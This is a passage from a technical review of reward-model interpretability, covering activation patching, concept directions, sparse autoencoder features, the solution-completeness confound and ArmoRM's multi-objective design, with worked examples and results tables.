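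That explanation can't work for the last MLP, because its output goes straight into the final sum and no later component can compensate for a change. If patching replaces $m_L$ at the last token with the vector from the rejected answer, $w \cdot u$ must change by exactly the difference between the two contributions. So if 5.60 is the last MLP's share of the gap between the answers, its patching effect should also be about 5.60, allowing for the rescaling.

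A detail of the method probably explains the discrepancy. The two answers usually differ in length, and the software copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, because the score is computed only from the last token's state. Patching other late sublayers can affect the last token only through the few attention sublayers that follow them. Early sublayers have many more attention sublayers after them, so patching them will appear to have larger effects whatever the model is judging. The paper doesn't give the lengths of these answers.

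The early effects also look too big. Swapping the quality of one answer for that of the other should change the score by roughly the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 points for helpfulness, but patching the first MLP changed it by 30. This MLP's output depends heavily on which word is at each position, and the two answers contain different words. Patching it leaves the network with the starting vectors of one text and the first MLP's output for another. The score probably changes mostly because the input is garbled. Nadaf's library includes a check for activations that fall outside the normal range, but the reported correlations come from the ordinary patching tool.

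The two examples above show how attribution can fail as a causal measure, so it is still a good rule not to treat it as one. However, the negative correlations are weak evidence about these two reward models. A better experiment would use many pairs of answers that differ in a single token, so that all positions line up. This would be feasible but slow, because patching all 64 sublayers for one pair took about 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours. The same experiment on unusual prompts could test the hypothesis in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) that reward models process rare kinds of preference in specialised circuits.

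### Fixing the neurons that track length and formatting

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervened inside two other reward models on far more data. They looked for individual neurons whose activations rose or fell with five surface properties of a response: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They then fixed those neurons at their median values, so the activations no longer differed between long and short responses. If the score depended on these neurons, the model's preference for long responses should weaken.

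The intervention weakened the preference for long responses in GRM but not in FsfairX. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, it covered 1.7% of all neurons. When GRM picked the best and worst of five responses, the best was the longer one in 54.9% of cases before the intervention and 51.7% after it. For exclamation marks, the share fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. In FsfairX, a larger model built on Llama 3, the intervention covered only 0.085% of neurons, and the share for length went from 63.2% to 63.4%. FsfairX clearly favours long responses, but the neurons that track length best, or at least the few that Shinoda and colleagues fixed, do not produce that preference.

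Most of the neurons Shinoda and colleagues identified were in early layers, and they conclude that the models pick up surface properties through shallow processing. This is consistent with the late depths Nadaf found, since a network can register length early and use it in the score much later. But Shinoda and colleagues located the neurons by correlation and did not compare the effects of early and late interventions, so their finding concerns only where the information is encoded.

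Language models show a similar mismatch. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the attention heads from which correctness is easiest to decode improved the models' answers little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

### Adding concept directions to the hidden state

Another way to intervene is to add a whole concept. Nadaf collected pairs of texts that differed in one concept, such as agreement with the user. Nadaf averaged the differences between their hidden states and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept direction $v$. Nadaf then added $\alpha v$ to the hidden state for six values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 and plotted the change in the score as a dose-response curve. The table shows the slope of each curve and the cosine between $v$ and the reward direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles).

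| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

Skywork's curves are almost perfectly straight, and Nadaf sees this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. It is hard to see how they could have been anything else. By default the software extracts and adds the direction at the final layer, where the score is simply a dot product with $w$. Leaving the rescaling aside, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score by

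$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v) = \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta,$$

which is a straight line for any direction at all, including a random one. The formula also predicts that slope divided by cosine should be the same for every concept, and for Skywork it is between 2.82 and 2.95 in all six rows. The curves therefore contain almost no information beyond the cosines. To learn whether the network uses a concept, one would have to add the direction at an earlier layer and let the remaining layers respond to it.

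The cosines mostly reflect the scores of the example texts. Since $v$ is proportional to the average final hidden state of the agreeing texts minus that of the others, $w \cdot v$ is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average scores. Skywork's agreement direction has a positive cosine because Skywork scored the agreeing texts higher on average.

This explains why adding either confidence or hedging raises Skywork's score in the table, even though they are opposites. The examples of each presumably scored higher than their counterparts for some other reason, perhaps because they were better written or more complete, and each direction picked up that difference as well.

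ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundredth of Skywork's or less, but its scores are smaller by a similar factor. One unit of the helpfulness direction adds 13% of the model's average gap on helpfulness pairs in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. For agreement, the figures are 16% and 4%. The cosines, which don't depend on units, do show a real difference. The maximum is 0.080 in ArmoRM and 0.340 in Skywork. A cosine of 0.080 is still well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But ArmoRM's cosines are with the averaged direction, so they are weak evidence of how the model weighs these concepts on a particular prompt.

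### Removing a direction

Researchers can also take a direction out. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, did this with five reward models. They calculated a direction $p$ from averages, much as Nadaf did, and removed everything that lay along it in the final hidden state:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The score then falls by $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. If $p$ is at right angles to the reward direction, the second factor is 0 and removing $p$ doesn't change the score, however easily a probe can read $p$.

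Two of the models make a good comparison because both are built on Llama 3.1 8B. One is from the Allen Institute for AI and the other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a later model than the one Nadaf studied. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's final hidden state to tell long correct solutions to school maths problems from short ones. Length was almost perfectly decodable from both, with an AUC (the chance that the classifier ranks a random long solution above a random short one) of 0.996 on the Allen model and 0.999 on Skywork.

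Both models contain information about length, but the Allen model depends on it much more. Before the length direction was removed, the Allen model preferred a long correct solution to an incorrect one in 56.2% of cases, compared with 81.2% for a short correct solution. Removing the direction raised the figure for long solutions to 75.5%. For Skywork, it rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which was not a significant change.

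Skywork does depend heavily on another surface property, hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", Skywork's accuracy dropped by an average of 27.1 percentage points over four benchmarks. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging, the drop was 0.8 points.

Part of this success follows from the method itself. Because $p$ is the difference between two average hidden states, removing it makes the average scores of the two groups of examples equal, whatever the model computes. But the method doesn't guarantee that removing $p$ will work on new questions or leave other judgements intact. On RewardBench 2, removing the hedging direction changed Skywork's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so in this model the penalty for hedging seems fairly separate from the judgements the benchmark tests.

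### What a reward for agreement would mean

Agreement has the highest cosine of Nadaf's six concepts in Skywork, but the model didn't reward flattery when Nadaf tested for it. The test gave Skywork and ArmoRM pairs of answers to a user who had made a false claim, with one answer flattering the user and the other correcting the mistake. Both models scored the flattering answers lower. The effect sizes (the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation) were −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM. They come from only two pairs per model, and two differences can easily be close to each other by chance, which makes the standard deviation small and the effect size very large.

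Nadaf interprets this to mean that Skywork rewards agreement with substance and penalises agreement that merely flatters. However, Skywork shows the same reversal for two other concepts. The verbosity and confidence directions both raise its score, but it scored the longer answer lower on three test pairs and the confident answer lower on two. It seems more likely that the example sets differ in ways that have little to do with the concepts.

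For agreement, one easily identified difference of this kind is whether the user is right. Imagine a reward model that gives 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point for agreeing with the user. If the user is right, the agreeing answer gets 4 points and the disagreeing one gets 0, so agreement seems to be worth +4. If the user is wrong, the agreeing answer gets 1 point and the correction gets 3, so agreement seems to be worth −2. The model would pass Nadaf's test for sycophancy even though it gives a bonus for agreeing. Averaging the two cases gives $(4 - 2)/2 = 1$, the true size of the bonus. This bonus would change the model's choice whenever the model is unsure of the facts and its advantage for the correct answer falls below 1 point.

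Fein and colleagues tested both cases on thousands of questions. They selected questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five models switched to the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions, with Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama at 31% and the Allen model at 58%. Bonuses for agreement are evidently common, and often large enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

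They then tried to remove the agreement direction. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Allen model sided with mistaken users less often (36.2% of cases, down from 50.0%), but its support for users who corrected one of its own mistakes fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the maths questions, support for these users fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and the model sided with mistaken users more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%). Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares its direction with signals the reward model needs.

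The imaginary model shows one way this could happen. If the examples used to calculate the direction include many users who are right, the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers contains correctness as well as agreement, so removing the direction removes some of both. Using equal numbers of right and wrong users would cancel the correctness part. If removing the resulting direction still caused damage, that would be much better evidence that the reward model itself doesn't separate agreeing with the user from being right.

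## Can the score be broken into features that people can name?

A researcher who calculates a direction from averages, as for agreement or hedging, has to choose the concept and the example texts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from the reward model's activations without any labels, and a language model usually names them afterwards. If the names were right, a reader could see how much each named feature raised or lowered a score.

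### The score as a sum of features

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a reward model on a large amount of text and save the hidden states from one layer. An encoder turns each hidden state $h$ into a list of activations $z_1, \dots, z_M$, one for each feature. $M$ is usually many times the number of entries in $h$. In the common TopK design, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to 0. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the features' directions $d_i$:

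$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i d_i,$$

where $c$ is a learned constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Because the autoencoder can use only $K$ features for each hidden state, it tends to learn directions that each fit a particular kind of text.

If the hidden states come from the final layer, the score splits in the same way. Leaving the rescaling aside,

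$$\text{score} = b + w \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (h - \hat{h}).$$

Nadaf calls $w \cdot d_i$ the feature's reward alignment. It is the number of points the score gains per unit of activation, and researchers can calculate it without running the reward model again.

Take the toy network from earlier, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$, and a dictionary of three features with $c = 0$. One answer gets these activations:

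| Feature | Direction | Activation | Reward alignment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Insult | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Bulleted list | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The list feature has the highest activation but the smallest effect on the score. The points add up to 1.1, and the rebuilt hidden state is $(1, 1.7, 1.6)$.

Suppose the true hidden state $h$ is $(1.2, 1.7, 1.6)$. The reconstruction is close, with a squared error under 1% of the squared length of $h$. But the true score is $2.4 - 1.7 + 0.8 = 1.5$, and the three features add up to only 1.1, which is 0.4 too low. A second answer with a true score of 1.3 and no reconstruction error would rank above the first when judged by the features, although the reward model scores the first higher.

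The error matters so much here because it lies along the reward direction, and the usual training objective weights errors in all directions equally. *IR³* (2026) adds a second term to the objective that specifically penalises errors along the reward direction. Nadaf's version lacks this term, and Nadaf notes that the full set of features leaves a small part of the variation in the score unexplained.

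The sum also works only at the final layer, since $w \cdot d_i$ doesn't give the effect on the score of a feature that later layers still process.

### Finding safety features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for features related to safety. They first trained two reward models, based on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, on hidden states from three quarters of the way through each network. They used ordinary web text first, then only the last token of each sentence in the preference data. This token, typically a full stop, tends to carry information about the whole sentence.

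To select features, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's activations over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where the constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature with 300 units of activation in chosen responses and 100 in rejected ones, with $C = 100$, gets $s_i = 200/500 = 0.4$. (These are plain sums, so a feature that is active in most sentences also gets a positive value if the chosen responses are simply longer.) GPT-4o then read texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative values, and rated how relevant each feature was to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5.

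This procedure finds features that differ between chosen and rejected responses. It doesn't use the reward direction, so the features it finds may not affect the score. The main test was therefore indirect. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the preference pairs by how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour, changed some of the training data according to the ranking, and trained new reward models. In one version they removed the lowest-ranked pairs. In the other they corrupted a small share of the labels to see whether they could damage safety alone. The table gives the new models' percentage accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

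| Change to the training data | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 4% of pairs removed using the features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| 5% of labels corrupted at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% of labels corrupted using the features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

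The corruption result is strong because safety scores fell by about 20 points in both models while chat scores stayed level, and the test used newly trained models and a separate benchmark. The features clearly identify the pairs from which a reward model learns what the safety benchmark measures.

The evidence that the features help to clean data is weaker. The gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points come from the best of five removal rates. With random removal, the smaller model's safety score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0 across those rates, so differences of almost two points can arise by chance. Removal using the features beat random removal at every rate. But when Shi and colleagues varied the autoencoder's settings, such as its layer or dictionary size, the smaller model's safety score after removal ranged from 91.1 to 94.5.

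Shi and colleagues also intervened on one feature, whose description by GPT-4o included refusing to take part in harmful activities and discouraging violence. Multiplying its activation by 5 raised the scores of the chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. So the reward model uses this feature, or something that depends on it. The small effect on chat is less informative, because multiplying by 5 changes nothing where the feature's activation is 0.

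### Dangerous topic, refusal or harm?

A feature with the label "safety" could be detecting at least three different things. It might detect that the conversation is about something dangerous, that the response refuses, or that the response would help someone do harm. Only the last comes close to a judgement about values. The three would be active on different responses:

| Response | Dangerous topic | Refusal | Harmful help |
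|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | on | on | off |
| Fulfils a dangerous request | on | off | on |
| Refuses a harmless request | off | on | off |
| Fulfils a harmless request | off | off | off |

When labellers choose between a response that refuses a dangerous request and one that fulfils it, a feature for the topic is active in both and mostly cancels out of $s_i$, as Shi and colleagues point out. But a refusal feature and a harmful-help feature separate these two responses equally well, and only harmless requests can distinguish the two features. GPT-4o's rating can't distinguish them either, because its instructions give "unsafe content or refusal" as examples of the top rating.

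The examples in SAFER's appendix, which include some fairly harmless requests, suggest that several of the features detect refusals. One feature, which GPT-4o described as refusal to provide illegal guidance, is more active on a chosen response that refuses to help rig online opinion polls and on a rejected response that refuses to explain how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use. Another feature is labeled "avoiding harmful stereotypes". In one example pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the rejected response refuses to help poison anyone. The feature is more active on that refusal, though no stereotype is involved.

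Two other labels conflict with the features' statistics. The feature with the highest contrast has $s_i = 0.59$, so it is at least 3.9 times as active over the chosen responses as over the rejected ones. But GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which the chosen responses should mostly avoid. The feature may detect refusals that mention the harmful material, or a topic that the chosen responses discuss at greater length.

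Shi and colleagues list a different feature among the negative ones, under the name "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o's explanation of it describes texts that promote respect, consent and safety. The feature's example scores suggest that it is active on refusals, including a refusal to give tips for a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. If so, this kind of refusal counted as a sign of unsafe behaviour in the ranking.

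The corruption test worked despite some wrong labels, so the ranking evidently doesn't depend on every label being right. It also doesn't require a feature that detects harm, because features that detect refusals would be enough to find the pairs in which labellers preferred a refusal.

### A reward model with the features inside

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a paper later published at the AAAI conference in 2026, avoided the reconstruction error by changing the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded all the layers above it, along with the decoder, and calculated the score straight from the features:

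$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i w_i,$$

with one learned weight $w_i$ for each feature. They called the design SARM. During preference training, the encoder stayed frozen while the layers below it and the weights $w_i$ changed.

The breakdown of the score is now exact, but it can have many terms. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, and $K$ is 3/64 of the hidden state's size. The largest version, built from an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, therefore has 65,536 features and up to 192 terms in each score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no clear meaning.

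These are some of the results on RewardBench 2, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| SARM-4B with a random encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 64.9 |

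SARM-4B has the best overall score in the paper's comparison, but the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores much higher and leads the benchmark's own results. Most of SARM-4B's lead over the older Skywork model comes from the Ties part, and it is slightly worse on factuality and safety. Still, the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, though the paper doesn't test this directly by comparing SARM-4B with an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer.

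The last row is a control in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points, so the learned features help, but the model without them still scored higher than ArmoRM. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's features are meaningful, because the layers below the encoder can learn to produce whatever activations make the score fit the labels.

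For the same reason, a feature's meaning may change during preference training, even though the encoder is frozen. Zhang and colleagues rightly labelled the features after training, so the labels describe features that preference training had already reshaped.

Smaller versions built from a 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 overall with the features at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 62.9 at layer 28. The first half of the network was therefore enough to make the judgements, at least once its layers had been trained to do so. This supports the suspicion that a preference can form well before it appears along an ordinary model's reward direction.

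To test whether they could adjust the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most strongly linked to safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of chosen responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses barely changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features are causally controllable.

Much of this follows from the formula. If a feature adds 0.5 points to a score, doubling its weight adds another 0.5, whatever the feature means. The change has no effect where the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore shows where this feature is active, which is mostly on preferred responses to safety prompts. A feature that detects polite refusals could behave the same way. Such a feature would still be useful to a developer who wants to adjust how much refusals count.

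### Random directions work almost as well

SparseRM, the small reward model by Liu and colleagues, is another check on whether the features themselves matter. From a frozen language model, they selected the 128 features that were active more often on preferred responses and the 128 active more often on rejected ones. They projected the hidden state onto these 256 directions and trained a small nonlinear network to turn the projections into a score, so the score is not a sum over features.

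Liu and colleagues compared several inputs for this network on Gemma-2-9B. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within 3 points of the selected ones in every case. A few hundred random projections preserve most of the distances between hidden states, which helps explain this result. The high accuracy therefore comes mostly from the language model's hidden states and only slightly from the choice of features.

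Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for a policy. The model with selected directions produced slightly better policies than the one with full hidden states, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to greater robustness on text unlike the training data. If they are right, the features are useful whether or not anyone can name them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a pattern in a reward model's sparse features to detect unstable preferences, which is also useful whether or not the features can be named.

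### The solution-completeness confound

A feature that separates good responses from bad ones may be tracking whether a response is finished. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using texts in which language models reason through problems. Each text already had a reward between −1 and 3 from reinforcement learning. Nagilla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 texts with a reward of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary language model, so the experiment concerns features selected by a reward, not features inside a reward model.

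They used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separated. It is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 over all the features, and 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and arranged the texts in two dimensions. They point out that this rise is partly circular, because they selected the features for separating the same texts on which they measured the separation. An autoencoder trained on general text, without these examples, reached only 0.02 even with the 50 features that differed most between the groups.

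Simple properties of the text also separated the groups. The high-reward texts had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the others. Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a boxed final answer and all closed their reasoning section, against 69% and 83% of the others. A classifier using only these three properties had an AUC of 0.70 (0.5 is chance), and one that counted words and phrases reached 0.84.

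Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects solution completeness. Their results better support the broader claim that the groups can be separated by wording alone. The 0.70 figure is uncertain by ±0.20, and the word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after they deleted the phrases and symbols that mark a final answer. Something else in the wording must therefore also distinguish the groups, perhaps because some kinds of problem are harder and earn lower rewards. Completeness is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, but it would be a mistake to label a feature "good reasoning" when it detects a finished answer.

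SARM's labels may contain this mistake. Zhang and colleagues show three sample texts for each of five features with positive weights, whose names include "Calculations and programming", "General advice" and "Ethical considerations". At least nine of the 15 texts state a final answer or sign off, with phrases such as "Happy reading!" and "Take care!". One sentence, about making a program easier to maintain, appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". The first text for "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." These features may partly detect that a response has ended properly. Fifteen texts are too few to tell, but researchers could test this by removing the last sentence from many responses and measuring how much the features' activations change.

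### How reliable are the labels?

The evidence for GPT-4o's labels is mostly that people agree with them. On 500 random features, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human raters gave the same safety rating to more than 80%, and never differed by more than 2 points. But both saw the same texts and followed the same instructions, so they could agree on a rating and both be wrong about what the feature detects. In SARM, GPT-4o found "no clear deviations" from the ethical theme in a set of texts, although the set includes the offer to answer more questions.

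The choice of sample texts can also distort the labels. In an early experiment, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained autoencoders on a small language model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in the fine-tuned model as detecting opinions about films, but it gave similar descriptions to 13 features in the original model, which is very unlikely to have had so many film features. All the sample texts were film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked like one for negative opinions about films. Labels for a reward model's features could be distorted in the same way if the sample texts all came from safety datasets.

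Marks and colleagues also tested the descriptions by asking GPT-4 to predict a feature's activations from its description alone, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. This is a better test than a rating because a vague or overly narrow description leads to poor predictions. They also trained two autoencoders of different sizes and kept only the features that appeared in both, because the set of learned features changes from one training run to the next.

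Researchers can also look for features tied to a chosen property by comparing examples that differ in that property. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies formatting features by comparing versions of a response in different formats. For safety, researchers could pair each dangerous or harmless request with both a refusal and a helpful answer, which would let them distinguish the three kinds of safety feature.

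Sparsity alone doesn't determine which feature represents which attribute, so *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen features to represent named attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence. This should make the names more reliable, but researchers must choose the attributes in advance, so these features cannot reveal a preference that nobody suspected.

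## How do multi-objective reward models score helpfulness, safety and honesty separately?

A multi-objective reward model scores a response separately on several named qualities, then combines the scores into the single number that reinforcement learning needs. The names come from the training labels, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards what each score means, as they do with a sparse autoencoder's features. The best-known open model of this kind is ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examined. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted people to be able to see, for example, that a high score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, and to change those shares.

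### Nineteen heads on a frozen network

ArmoRM starts from FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained on overall preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. (Shinoda and colleagues tried to weaken this model's preference for long responses and failed.) Wang, Xiong and colleagues took off its output layer, froze everything else and added 19 attribute heads. Each head is a single row of weights that reads the final hidden state at the last token:

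$$r_i(x, y) = w_i \cdot h(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. They fitted each $w_i$ by linear regression, which minimises the squared difference between the head's score and the rating in the dataset, with all ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Most responses have ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, and the regression skips the missing ones. Because the hidden states are frozen, the heads have no adjustable weights in common, so fitting them together gives the same result as fitting each one alone on its own data. These are the data:

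| Dataset | Examples | Heads | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 200 people in the US |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe | People |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | A language model |
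| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score | Not named |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | Not named |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Judge model's rating | Not named |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (shares UltraFeedback's instruction following) | Not named |

The paper names the raters only for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The entries for BeaverTails and CodeUltraFeedback are based on the titles of their original papers, which describe BeaverTails as a human-preference dataset and CodeUltraFeedback as an LLM-as-a-judge dataset.

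ArmoRM's honesty score is an estimate of how GPT-4 would rate a response for honesty. Its safety score was learned from yes-or-no labels in a single dataset. The model has two helpfulness heads, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept separate because different raters had followed different instructions. The HelpSteer head was trained only on business tasks such as summarising a document, so its score for an answer about explosives is an extrapolation.

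### The gating network

A gating network decides how much each head counts. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which contains nothing about the response, so all responses to the same prompt get the same gating weights. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and ends in a softmax, so its 19 outputs $g_i(x)$ are positive and sum to 1. The final score, before a correction for verbosity, is

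$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x, y).$$

Take a model with only three heads, and a full answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for verbosity. On a dangerous request, the gating weights might be (0.2, 0.75, 0.05), which gives

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.355.$$

Now suppose the request only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and the safety head wrongly gives the answer 0.2 again. With gating weights of (0.75, 0.1, 0.15), the score is

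$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.755.$$

Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so what matters is how these scores compare with those of a refusal:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Score on the dangerous request | Score on the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.355 | 0.755 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.705 | 0.195 |

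The refusal scores 0.35 points higher on the dangerous request. Safety contributes +0.525 to this gap, helpfulness −0.14 and verbosity −0.035. On the harmless request, the full answer scores much higher, even though the safety head scores it incorrectly.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss and keeping the heads frozen. They multiplied the scores by a learned factor that started at 100. At that value, the factor raises the preference probability for the better of two responses whose scores differ by 0.05 from $\sigma(0.05) \approx 0.51$ to $\sigma(5) \approx 0.99$. The small scale of the head scores also explains why Nadaf measured gaps of only 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

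Because every head is linear, the final score can also be written as

$$R(x, y) = \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i\Big) \cdot h(x, y).$$

For any one prompt, ArmoRM works like an ordinary reward model with one reward direction, but the direction changes from prompt to prompt. Its gating network can implement a preference for brief answers to some prompts and thorough answers to others, which an ordinary reward model would have to implement in its earlier layers.

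The gating weights are trained only to predict choices, so they may not show what matters for each prompt. If the direction labelled "code readability" predicted which medical answers people prefer, the gating network would learn to use it for medical questions. The gating network has about 6.3 million weights, compared with 77,824 in the 19 heads together, so it has room for many such uses.

### Removing the correlation with verbosity

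In the example, 0.135 of the full answer's 0.755 points came directly from verbosity. Some of the other 0.62 may have come from it indirectly, since Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the heads' scores were highly correlated with verbosity. The gating weights can't be negative, so the gating network has no way to subtract this effect. They therefore corrected each head before combining them:

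$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

and chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with the HelpSteer verbosity head over the responses in UltraFeedback.

With ordinary correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the slope of a line fitted through the two scores. If helpfulness rises by 0.4 on average when verbosity rises by 1, then $\lambda = 0.4$ and the full answer's helpfulness falls from 0.8 to $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.44$. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used rank correlation, which has no such formula for $\lambda_i$, so finding it takes a numerical search. Taken literally, the subtraction formula reduces the verbosity head's own score to 0, since nothing else would remove its correlation with itself.

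The correction guarantees zero correlation only on average and only on UltraFeedback. A head could still give higher scores to long answers on coding questions and to short ones on trivia. The correction also treats padding and useful detail alike, so if the longer responses in UltraFeedback really were more helpful, it removes that part of the helpfulness score too.

### RewardBench results in June 2024

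These are ArmoRM's accuracies on the original RewardBench, in per cent, next to those of FsfairX, a GPT-4 judge and a much larger reward model from Nvidia:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| FsfairX (8 billion) | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Nemotron-4 reward model (340 billion) | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
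| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 |

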